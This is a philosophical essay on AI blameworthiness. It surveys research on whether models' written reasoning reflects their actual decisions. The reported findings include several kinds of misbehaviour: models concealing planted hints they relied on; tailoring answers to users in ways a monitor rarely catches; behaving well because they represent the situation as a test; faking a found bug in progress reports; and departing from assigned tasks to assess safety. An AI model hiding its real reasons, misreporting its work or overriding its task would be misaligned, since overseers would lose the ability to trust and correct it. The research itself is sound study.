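Philosophers disagree about whether to blame psychopaths. Véliz cites Levy's argument that psychopaths aren't full moral agents, because they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and aren't responsible for being the way they are. Michael McKenna also thinks they are incapable of moral understanding. Semler points out that they might instead understand morality and choose to ignore it, or lack the motivation to follow it, in which case they could simply be bad moral agents. Watson takes a middle position in "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011). He thinks that psychopaths' cruelty is really theirs, so we can condemn them for it, but that they lack the moral competence needed to be accountable. Attributionists such as Matthew Talbert would blame psychopaths, since their actions show how little other people matter to them.

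Philosophers also disagree about what psychopaths lack. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, sharing the feeling. On the psychological account she relies on, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, while autistic people show the opposite pattern. She concludes that moral agency depends on affective empathy. Jeanette Kennett had argued that moral agency doesn't require empathy at all. Her evidence was autistic people, whom she took to lack empathy and yet to deliberate conscientiously about right and wrong.

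Semler objects that psychopaths differ from other people in more than their feelings. Paul Litton argues that they have a wide range of problems governing themselves rationally, which might explain why they respond so poorly to reasons. Psychopaths can also feel pleasure and pain, so they are a poor test of whether moral agency requires sentience. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She mentions evidence that more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate pain better, and suggests that moral emotions may require a certain degree of sensitivity.

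To find out whether feeling matters in itself, we would need an agent that had no moral emotions but reliably gave weight to other people's interests. The psychopathic electrician isn't such an agent, because he wants his evening off and gives no weight to the tenant's safety. An unfeeling AI system might be one. It might also have no selfish desires that could compete with other people's interests.

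The psychopath could write as good a paragraph about the danger to householders as the assistant did. So if we excuse him because he gives other people's interests no weight in his decisions, we can't tell from the assistant's chain of thought whether the same excuse applies to it. But if we excuse him because he can't feel guilt, the excuse also applies to an assistant without feelings, however much weight it gives to other people's interests.

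## The view that shared practice decides who can be blamed

On the views discussed so far, whether an AI assistant can deserve blame depends on its capacities, such as whether it can respond to moral reasons or feel guilt. Some philosophers start instead by asking what people accomplish by blaming and who can take part in the practice. Suppose the assistant had written the electrician's dishonest reference and a householder got hurt. On this approach, the householder might have a good reason to blame the assistant even if nobody knew what went on inside it.

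People do react to software in ways that resemble blame. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes the writer's resentment of the LinkedIn app, whose stream of notifications makes the writer feel "manipulated and used". The writer resents the values that seemed to lie behind how the app worked, which is different from ordinary anger at a machine that doesn't work. The writer asks whether such reactions could make a machine responsible in at least some sense.

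### What blame does

Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming people has several valuable effects, and that we have a reason to blame other kinds of things if blaming them would have enough of the same effects. They use "blame" broadly, to include open anger, silent resentment and even calmly unfriending someone online. They limit the argument to AI systems that are agents in List's minimal sense. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety.

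| Function of blame | What it does among people | Does it work with an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Makes the guilty suffer | Probably not, because blame can't hurt the system |
| Changing behaviour | Gets the person to act differently | Yes, if the system can learn from blame or people reprogram it |
| Conversation | Starts a discussion of what was wrong | Yes, at least among the people discussing it |
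| Protest | Puts on record that the victim deserved better | Yes |
| Signalling | Shows others which norms the blamer cares about | Yes |
| Managing relationships | Adjusts trust after someone breaks an expectation | Yes, to an important extent |

Altehenger and Menges don't mind that blaming an AI system wouldn't serve retribution, because they reject the idea that the suffering of the guilty is good in itself. They are hopeful that blame could change the system's behaviour. A supervisor could review complaints and alter the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints directly. They suggest that a machine might even respond to blame better than a person, since it wouldn't relapse through weakness of will or try to blame someone else. But a system that learned from complaints might learn to avoid complaints rather than harm, for example by hiding its mistakes.

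They doubted in 2024 that language models could take a full part in a conversation about their own wrongdoing, because the models couldn't explain how they had reached their decisions. They answer that people often discuss the wrongs of those who can't reply. We still talk about what American slaveholders did, and doing so sharpens our own moral judgement. Protest doesn't require the wrongdoer to take part either. People protest against a dictator who will never hear of it, partly to show themselves and fellow sufferers that they are standing up for something.

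These comparisons show that we can blame someone who can't hear us, but they don't show that we can blame something that could never have understood it was doing wrong. A dead slaveholder can't hear our blame, but he could once understand that owning people was wrong, and we blame him for what he did then.

The relationship function has a different weakness. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, the butler Stevens thinks a great butler must take the utmost care over the staff plan. If he became careless, his employer could give the job to someone else. Altehenger and Menges imagine a household that replaces Stevens with an AI system, which begins to neglect the staff plan to search the internet for bargains. The household stops relying on it and orders another. Following T. M. Scanlon, Altehenger and Menges count this as blame, and they compare it to revoking a ferry company's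 licence after a fatal accident.

But a household would also replace a circuit breaker that had started to trip at random, and nobody would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges could reply that the breaker makes no decisions and has no priorities. That is a good reply, but it makes the difference between blaming a thing and discarding it depend on what the thing is like, since the response is equally useful in both cases.

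### Useful blame and deserved blame

In Darwall's terms, the functions in the table all give the wrong kind of reason to think someone is to blame. If the injured householder's neighbours denounce the assistant, they may comfort her and show one another that they care about safe wiring, but the assistant could still be blameless.

Altehenger and Menges accept this. They say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is fitting, deserved and permissible, and they don't try to settle whether an AI system could deserve it. This is one reason they claim only that there is a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh.

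They also argue that blaming a system might be justified even if the system didn't deserve it. The usual objection to blaming an innocent person is that it hurts her unfairly. If blame can't hurt an AI system, this objection doesn't apply, and the good effects of blaming the system might be enough to justify it.

But undeserved blame is mistaken as well as unfair. Someone who tells the assistant that it should have known better implies that it could have. If she is sure that it couldn't, she can't sincerely say this, whatever good it might do. She could pretend, but that would lose some of the benefits. Altehenger and Menges point out that bystanders learn a lot about people from their blame, because blame is often nearly automatic and so hard to fake. They would learn much less if people started blaming machines to display their values. Sincere anger would still be informative, but it would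 be mistaken if the assistant couldn't have known better.

People can also get most of the benefits without making the error. Pedestrians can protest to the company that built the self-driving car, and they can call the car's priorities unacceptable without supposing that the car could have recognized this.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, also begins with human practice. He is more interested in the various ways people hold things responsible than in widening the class of agents, and he wants to find general mechanisms that could apply to many kinds of object. Like Chai and Railton, he points to the fines people impose on corporations. He adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that surpasses humans in general intelligence.

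Tigard acknowledges R. Jay Wallace's objection that accounts based on consequences don't fully explain our attitudes and may fail to separate wrongdoers from everyone else. The second part is serious. If punishing an innocent electrician would frighten other electricians into testing their wiring, someone who looked only at consequences would have a reason to punish him and no way of saying that he wasn't to blame. Tigard grants that his proposal departs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to one another. The proposal is more plausible as an account of how to correct and restrict machines than of what they deserve.

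### Anger with nowhere to go

People may keep feeling an emotion after they have decided it is misplaced. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, imagines a self-driving car that injures somebody. Bystanders may be angry with the driver until they discover that there isn't one. If they also agree that the car isn't a proper target, they are still angry but have nobody to direct their anger at. Designers can make such feelings more likely. The makers of PARO, a robot seal for patients in hospitals and nursing homes, advertise that it responds as if it were alive.

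Tollon calls an emotion fitting if there is a distinctive sort of reason to feel it toward its object. He thinks AI systems are exempt rather than excused, at least for now, because they are the wrong kind of thing to resent on any occasion. He therefore recommends taking Strawson's objective attitude toward them, and applies this to attributability and answerability as well as accountability.

That seems too sweeping, given Darwall's contrast between blame and disesteem. An assistant that could weigh danger and honesty but couldn't take up a demand would be exempt from resentment, but we might still think badly of how it treats strangers.

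Tollon's discussion of small children is more helpful. He says that adults scold them to help them develop, not because they deserve it. Blaming an AI system to change its behaviour would be similar. A developer might get very good results by training a model on thousands of angry messages, but this would still be training.

### Who belongs to the moral community

*Statistically responsible artificial intelligences* (Smith and Vickers 2021) treats shared practice as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. On its version of Strawson's view, an AI system is morally responsible only if the moral community is disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes such as resentment, and it actually has the capacities that members of the community ordinarily have.

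Surveys provide some evidence of the community's disposition. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha ran two experiments with 200 participants each. Participants read about bail decisions that involved either a person or an AI program, and rated that person or program on eight notions of responsibility. They blamed the program about as much as a person for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. However, they gave the person more of the kinds of responsibility that concern the present and the future. These results suggest that many people are willing to apply the word "blame" to a program, but the ratings don't show whether participants resented the program or only meant that it had caused a bad result.

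Even if people wholeheartedly blamed a program, that wouldn't show that it deserved blame. In the late Middle Ages, French courts tried pigs for killing children. The participants may have been sincere, and their institutions supported them, but no verdict could make a pig able to understand that it shouldn't kill. If being blamed were enough to make something blameworthy, the courts could not have been wrong about the pigs.

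Smith and Vickers avoid this result by requiring real capacities. They follow the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who thinks that what we expect of one another depends on which capacities are statistically ordinary among us. To be responsible, an agent must be able to have reactive attitudes, to see them as demands for a certain kind of treatment, and to respond to them. Smith and Vickers hold that emotions partly make up these attitudes, so only an AI with an inner life and the right emotional capacities could be responsible. An AI system without emotions is exempt, however well it mimics us. They compare such a system to Winston, an AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*. Winston arranges its owner's assassination because it calculates that a public killing will draw the most attention to his announcement.

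They consider the objection that unfeeling AI systems could become common enough to change what counts as ordinary. They answer that if the number of children soared, we wouldn't start treating children as full members of the moral community. There would just be more exempt beings. This is surely right about children, but it counts against the appeal to statistics. If children outnumbered adults, adult capacities would still be the ones that mattered, even though they would no longer be the most common. Something about the capacities themselves must make them matter.

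It would also be hard to tell whether a system had the required emotions. Smith and Vickers recommend the caution of octopus researchers, who credit an animal with a human-like capacity only when nothing else explains its behaviour. Training on a vast number of human apologies could nearly always explain a language model's apparent remorse. The rule would keep us from blaming a model that only mimics remorse, but it would probably also exclude one that really felt it.

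Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it weren't conscious. But whether we can love something is a poor guide to whether we can blame it, since parents love a newborn baby, who can't yet owe them anything.

### Standing that people confer

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that the attention to capacities is misplaced. He thinks people bear commitments because of their position in a shared practice, and that this standing is not a capacity a system could have or lack. He takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes language as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who asserts something commits herself to defending it, and the other players keep track of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled to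 it, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Suppose the assistant writes that the electrician has an excellent safety record, and the owner signs and sends the letter. On Fenoglio's account, the claim is the owner's, though the assistant supplied the words. If the new employer learns about the shock, he will challenge her, and her word will count for less in future.

Fenoglio describes exchanges between people and language models as asymmetric because people do all the scorekeeping. Only people decide whether the model's output is correct, and only they bear the commitments and consequences when somebody acts on it. The output has no practical standing until a person takes it up, even if only to reject it. He holds that a more capable model would only make this easier to forget, and that evidence that a model can report on its own internal states wouldn't change it either. To undertake a commitment,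 a participant must be in a position where others can challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements. Fenoglio says that no behaviour could show that a system is in this position, and that he intends this.

A football referee's position is similar. A spectator may know the rules better than anyone else in the stadium, but play doesn't stop if she blows a whistle, because the league hasn't appointed her referee.

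But a league can also appoint an official who has never learned the rules. His decisions will count, but he will still have been a bad choice. So we need to ask who is fit for a standing as well as who has it. Institutions backed the masters who denied slaves any standing, and it is hard to explain what those masters got wrong without mentioning what the slaves could understand and do. Fenoglio might answer that slaves held one another to account and so had standing in a practice of their own. But then he would need to explain why AI models that corrected one another couldn't acquire standing in the same way. He says that conventions that emerge among models count as norms only when people adopt them, which assumes that adoption by people has an authority that adoption by models lacks.

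He leaves open whether AI systems could meet his criterion under future institutions. Suppose a new law requires each assistant to answer complaints about its letters, pay compensation from its own fund, and stop writing references after a third proven lie. People could then challenge the assistant, sanction it and withdraw its right to be believed. If that is enough for standing, a legislature could give standing to a system that understands nothing, much as the courts did with pigs. Otherwise, the assistant must lack something that no law can supply, and we have to ask about its capacities.

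Fenoglio's account is more persuasive as a description of present practice. When an assistant's letter causes harm today, the people who sent it and the company that sells the assistant have to answer for it. The account doesn't establish whether the assistant could ever deserve blame too.

### Sharing the blame

Altehenger and Menges take seriously the worry, which Véliz shares, that blaming an AI system would let its makers escape blame. They reply that they claim only that there is a reason to blame the system. Other reasons may outweigh it, so it may sometimes be better to blame only the company. They add that in some cases no person is at fault, so blaming the system lets no one escape. Even when a person is at fault, they think it can be worth blaming the system on the spot. For example, if a waiter robot served white customers first, other customers might want to show solidarity with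 the people it had ignored, and its designer wouldn't be in the room.

The worry partly rests on treating blame as a fixed sum, so that blaming the machine reduces the company's share. Compensation works like this, since a victim paid in full by one party usually can't collect again from another. But two burglars who rob a house together can each be wholly to blame. Even if the assistant could also be to blame for writing the letter, the owner's request would be no more honest and the developer's training no more careful.

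Victims can also get compensation without anyone having to blame a machine. Tigard cites a 1983 case in which an American jury awarded $10 million for a death caused by a robot.

However, even if blame is unlimited, people have only so much attention. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked participants about imaginary accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether person or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. So a company may also escape blame because people concentrate on the person at the wheel, or on the owner who signed the letter.

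There will also be accidents for which no person is to blame. Tollon discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would expect him to feel regret, and perhaps to apologise to the family and try to console them. A developer whose careful tests missed a fault in the assistant would be in a similar position. Its managers could apologise to the injured householder, pay for her treatment and repair the model without accepting blame or passing it to the assistant.

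## Whether models act on the considerations they weigh

Before the assistant declined to write the reference, it wrote that householders could get hurt. That danger may have been its reason for declining. But people often write such sentences when they refuse requests, so the assistant might have written one as a matter of style after something else had determined its decision.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer it has already settled on, the text may help the computation without describing it, or the text may carry information in a code that people can't read. Nobody can reliably detect these failures just by reading the text. Experimenters have to change what the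 model reads, what it has written so far, or what happens inside the network, and see whether the answer changes.

The experiments' results are relevant to all four tests for weighing a consideration (sensitivity, treating it as a reason, generality, and revision under criticism). But most of the experiments use exam questions or factual puzzles, and few of the considerations in them are moral.

### Planted hints

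One common experiment gives a model the same exam question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably made the difference, and the experimenter can check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an experiment on models including the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

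*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Given 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs (29%). An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, and model size made little difference.

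These percentages depend heavily on the scoring. The Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also tried a method that accepted any chain of thought containing a telltale phrase, such as one about what the professor believes, and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by the Claude judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
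|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models seem to have usually mentioned the professor but often argued as if the subject matter alone had settled the question. An expert's opinion is a good reason to reconsider an answer, but it is a fault to follow that opinion and present the answer as based on something else.

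Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, nearly twice Anthropic's, probably in part because the hints were blunter and the scoring more generous. So no single number measures how faithful a model is. Users often see less than the judges did. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their chains of thought but only 29% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never mentioned it in a final answer.

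### Mentioning something and deciding on it

An assistant with access to a firm's mail will come across considerations that nobody mentioned in the request. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation by giving 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a clue to the user's outlook, such as their politics or whether they judge actions by consequences or duties. The clue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

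A model can write that the user cares about consequences and then argue for the option with the best consequences, without writing that it is tailoring its answer to the user. Gema and colleagues therefore counted how often the chain of thought included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that match the user's outlook, and $V$ is the share of those matching answers with such a decision in the chain of thought, then $F(1-V)$ is the share of all answers that match without one.

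For every model, $V$ was lower for clues that came through a tool than for clues in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for a summary. The difference between tool and message was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference.

The team also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to spot the tailored answers. Given one answer that followed the user's outlook and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more tailored about 72% of the time. Letting it also read the chain of thought improved this by less than two percentage points.

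Some of these matches may be coincidences. Each scenario appears once with each outlook, so a model that always took the same side would match the user half the time. The models matched in 43% to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of coincidental matches by counting only cases in which the model had stayed uncommitted when it had no clue. Still, some chains of thought may record no decision to tailor the answer because the model did not make one.

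When the clue had an effect, it was often the wrong kind. A user's belief in strict duties is a reason to explain how an option fits those duties, but not to think that the board should vote differently on the refugees.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When they got stuck, he walked past and brushed one cord so that it swung. Many soon thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but most believed the idea had simply come to them. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even when Maier pressed them.

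Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described this experiment in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) and added their own. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

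The shoppers and Maier's subjects made different mistakes. The position of the stockings affected the choice without being a reason for it, so a shopper who praised the knit had probably made up that reason afterwards. Maier's subjects acted for a good reason, that a swinging cord would come within reach, and were wrong only about where the idea had come from.

A model that leaves out a hint could be making either mistake. An agent can have a reason that its report omits or gets wrong, and it can report a plausible reason that it didn't have. Huckleberry Finn, for example, may have had a good reason to help Jim even though he thought poorly of his own conduct. The human experiments used such different tasks and scoring that they can't be used to compare how accurately people and models report their reasons. But they rule out the argument that a model can't act for reasons because its reports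 are often wrong, since the same argument would apply to people.

The shoppers explained themselves after choosing, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and could help produce it.

### Changing what the model has written

If the written reasoning helps to produce the answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short earlier Claude models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. This result is old, and it is also ambiguous because the model might have ignored the text, or it might have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful person would.

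More recent work shows that the steps a model writes out can help it reach its answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) suppressed a part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that seems to hold intermediate results. The model's scores on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They think the model stored some of the intermediate results in the written text instead.

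But a model will also argue for something it didn't choose. In another of their experiments, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then started its reply with the option it hadn't chosen and let it continue. It argued for that option in 88% of cases and stopped in 11%. When they started its reply with a factual error instead, it argued for the error only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

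People do something similar. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

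So an argument in a model's output may merely continue the text before it. If the owner's software began every reply with "Here is the reference you asked for", the assistant might defend the flattering letter, and we would learn little from this about what it would have done without that opening.

Models tend to act on decisions stated in their reasoning. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which alignment training leads models to depart from the task they were given. When a model's reasoning explicitly aimed at doing the task, the model nearly always did it. The departures usually followed reasoning that lacked this explicit aim. GPT-4o, an older model, typically discussed how the documents were organised and never mentioned what had overridden the task. Claude Sonnet's reasoning often looked responsible but assessed safety instead of doing what the task required.

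### Changing a concept inside the network

Gurnee and colleagues also found a way to read and edit some of the concepts a model uses without writing them down. At each layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, the network's state is a long list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. They calculated how a small change in this state would alter the final layer, at that position or later, and averaged the result over a thousand passages:

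$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix and then applying the network's usual output step gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model write at some point. This technique is called the Jacobian lens. The words on the list need not appear in the reply. For example, when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list for the middle layers includes "spider", which is in neither the question nor the answer.

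To test whether the model was using this concept, the researchers measured how strongly the state pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the appropriate new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "six", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. This took effect later in the network than exchanging the animals did, so the model was apparently using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. In some cases the same edit also worked for different questions. After they exchanged "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

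This kind of flexibility is part of treating a consideration as a reason. The three-input scorer lacked it, because danger could only push it toward declining. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching. The lens showed words for repeating in the happy case and for switching in the sad case, and exchanging them reversed the model's choice. So the model's assessment of which option suited the outcome seems to have determined its choice, although the prompt had practically told it how to make that assessment.

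Another experiment shows that a model's report can differ from the information it acts on. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read their question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A model could similarly give a sincere-looking but false account of why it refused a request.

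### Implanted honesty

One experiment in the same study comes closer to moral reasons. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted unfinished tasks to ask Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on what it should be doing, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They did not train it on honest conduct itself. They then placed it in 27 situations in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, faked one, and now had to report its progress.

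This time, nobody asked the model to reflect. Its average score fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it, on a scale from 0 (openly admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting it as real). Using the lens, the researchers found that words such as "honest" and "ethical" had become more prominent inside the network. When they removed 176 directions for such words from the trained model, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the original model made no difference. In a second set of situations, which tempted the model to deceive users, removing similar directions undid only part of the improvement.

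This is strong evidence that moral concepts can affect a model's conduct without appearing in anything it writes. It is weaker evidence that the model treats honesty as a reason, because the implanted concepts may simply make disclosure more likely in general. The researchers could test whether the concepts still make disclosure more likely when it would betray a patient's confidence.

The study also found that models sometimes internally represent a situation as "fake" or "fictional", and that suppressing these representations could make them behave badly. A model that behaves well because it represents its situation as a possible test resembles Kant's grocer, who is honest because honesty is good for business.

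The lens lists concepts but doesn't show how the model relates them, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. If "danger", "letter" and "refuse" all appeared before the assistant declined, we couldn't tell whether the network represented the danger as a reason against writing the letter. The basic lens also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and no one can interpret some of its lists. An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from a company studying its own systems.

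### Predicting what a model will do next

If a consideration really guided a model's decision, then knowing about it should help us predict the model's decisions in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. Other models saw a model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. If $A_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the measure of success is

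$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the explanations have closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction (9 of the 30 points). In the actual results, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. A model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So a model's explanations seem to draw on something about the model that an outsider can't easily supply.

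This is the best recent evidence that models' stated reasons have some connection with how they decide. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

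The principle it gave would have ruled out swerving both times, so it can't have settled both choices. A preference for sparing women would explain both of them. If that is what happened, GPT-5.2 did respond to a consideration, but gave a different and more respectable one. (Each model answered each version only once, so chance might also explain the change.)

A model's answer can depend on the wording of a question as well as its facts. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave people and language models realistic moral dilemmas. Most of the models, which were older than the ones Mayne and colleagues tested, leaned toward answering "no", so they could give opposite advice about the same dilemma when the question was worded the other way round. The human participants didn't have this bias.

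Irrelevant features influence people's judgements too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which people read a set of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. If an occasional influence of this kind counted as a failure of sensitivity, almost everyone would fail. It is more serious when a model's answer depends mainly on irrelevant features, and researchers can discover that only by asking the same question in many ways.

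### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

Most tests of moral reasoning check whether a model reaches the approved verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. Fifty-two of them compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, such as the majority view of crowd workers. Thirty-three had the models give a justification, and only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable rather than whether it matched a particular answer. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people often disagree about moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer to match.

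Asking a model for justifications helps only if the scorer can tell good reasons from fluent writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of the considerations that matter. A model could perform well by imitating moral reasoning, so the paper calls for tests that try to expose the imitation.

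Snoswell and colleagues think the most serious gap concerns what they call moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the facts that matter morally. (In terms of the four tests, this is closer to generality than to sensitivity.) About a third of the papers tested it in some form, but nearly all used cases in which the researchers had already selected the morally relevant facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model knows when to ask for more.

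The electrician example shows the difference. Someone asked "Should an employer hide a safety incident in a reference?" has already been told most of what matters morally. In the harder version, the owner asks for a friendly letter without mentioning the flat, and the incident report is among 400 emails about invoices and van repairs. A human clerk who read the report there and saw what it meant for the letter would have noticed a reason without anyone's help.

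Models show some signs of noticing unstated dangers. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and felt better. Before the user had asked for anything, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose, it showed "safe". But warnings about Tylenol overdoses are common in training text, so this is weak evidence that models can notice dangers that are new to them. Chai and Railton describe language models' ability to handle "What if?" questions as still relatively shallow, and that ability matters most in unfamiliar cases.

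Noticing a reason is also different from acting on it. Snoswell and colleagues argue that current models' understanding of moral concepts is much better than their behavior. If they are right, high scores on moral reasoning tests are a poor guide to which considerations will affect what a model does in a task such as writing a letter.

### Good objections and mere pressure

The evidence on revision under criticism is weaker. Models often change their answers when someone objects, but they may only be giving way to pressure. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi found that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in reply to them than when they compared the two positions side by side. Detailed reasoning also persuaded the models more, even when its conclusion was wrong.

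If a model judges the same argument differently when a user is pressing it, the model is giving weight to the user's displeasure, or something like it. But the side-by-side comparisons suggest that such a model can assess arguments better than it does in conversation. The test requires only the capacity, so this counts somewhat in the model's favour, as it would for a clerk who knows that her boss's argument is bad but agrees with it to keep the peace.

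Some of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey test whether instructions can steer a model toward a different moral outlook. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether a model revises its moral views. An assistant can reason like a Kantian for one client and like a utilitarian for another, because each asked it to, without changing its mind.

### Experiments on the electrician's letter

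The evidence that models are sensitive to relevant considerations is strong but limited. Hints, clues and dangers all change what models do, but so do things that should make no difference. Researchers could measure how much weight our assistant gives to danger by varying the risk to householders across hundreds of wordings of the request, along with irrelevant details such as the electrician's surname. The risk should have a much larger effect than the surname or the wording.

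Existing evidence on whether models treat considerations as reasons shows that they can use a concept flexibly in factual inferences, but it doesn't yet show that they can do the same with a moral consideration. A decisive experiment would need two requests, one where danger counts against writing a letter and one where it counts in favor. In the first, the owner wants a letter that hides the shock. In the second, she asks whether to write and warn the new employer, although the electrician has begged her not to. Researchers would then suppress the concept of danger inside the network.

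| Request | If danger works as a reason, suppressing it makes the assistant | If danger only triggers refusals, suppressing it makes the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Write a letter that hides the shock | More willing to write | More willing to write |
| Advise on whether to write a warning | Less inclined to advise writing | No less inclined to advise writing |

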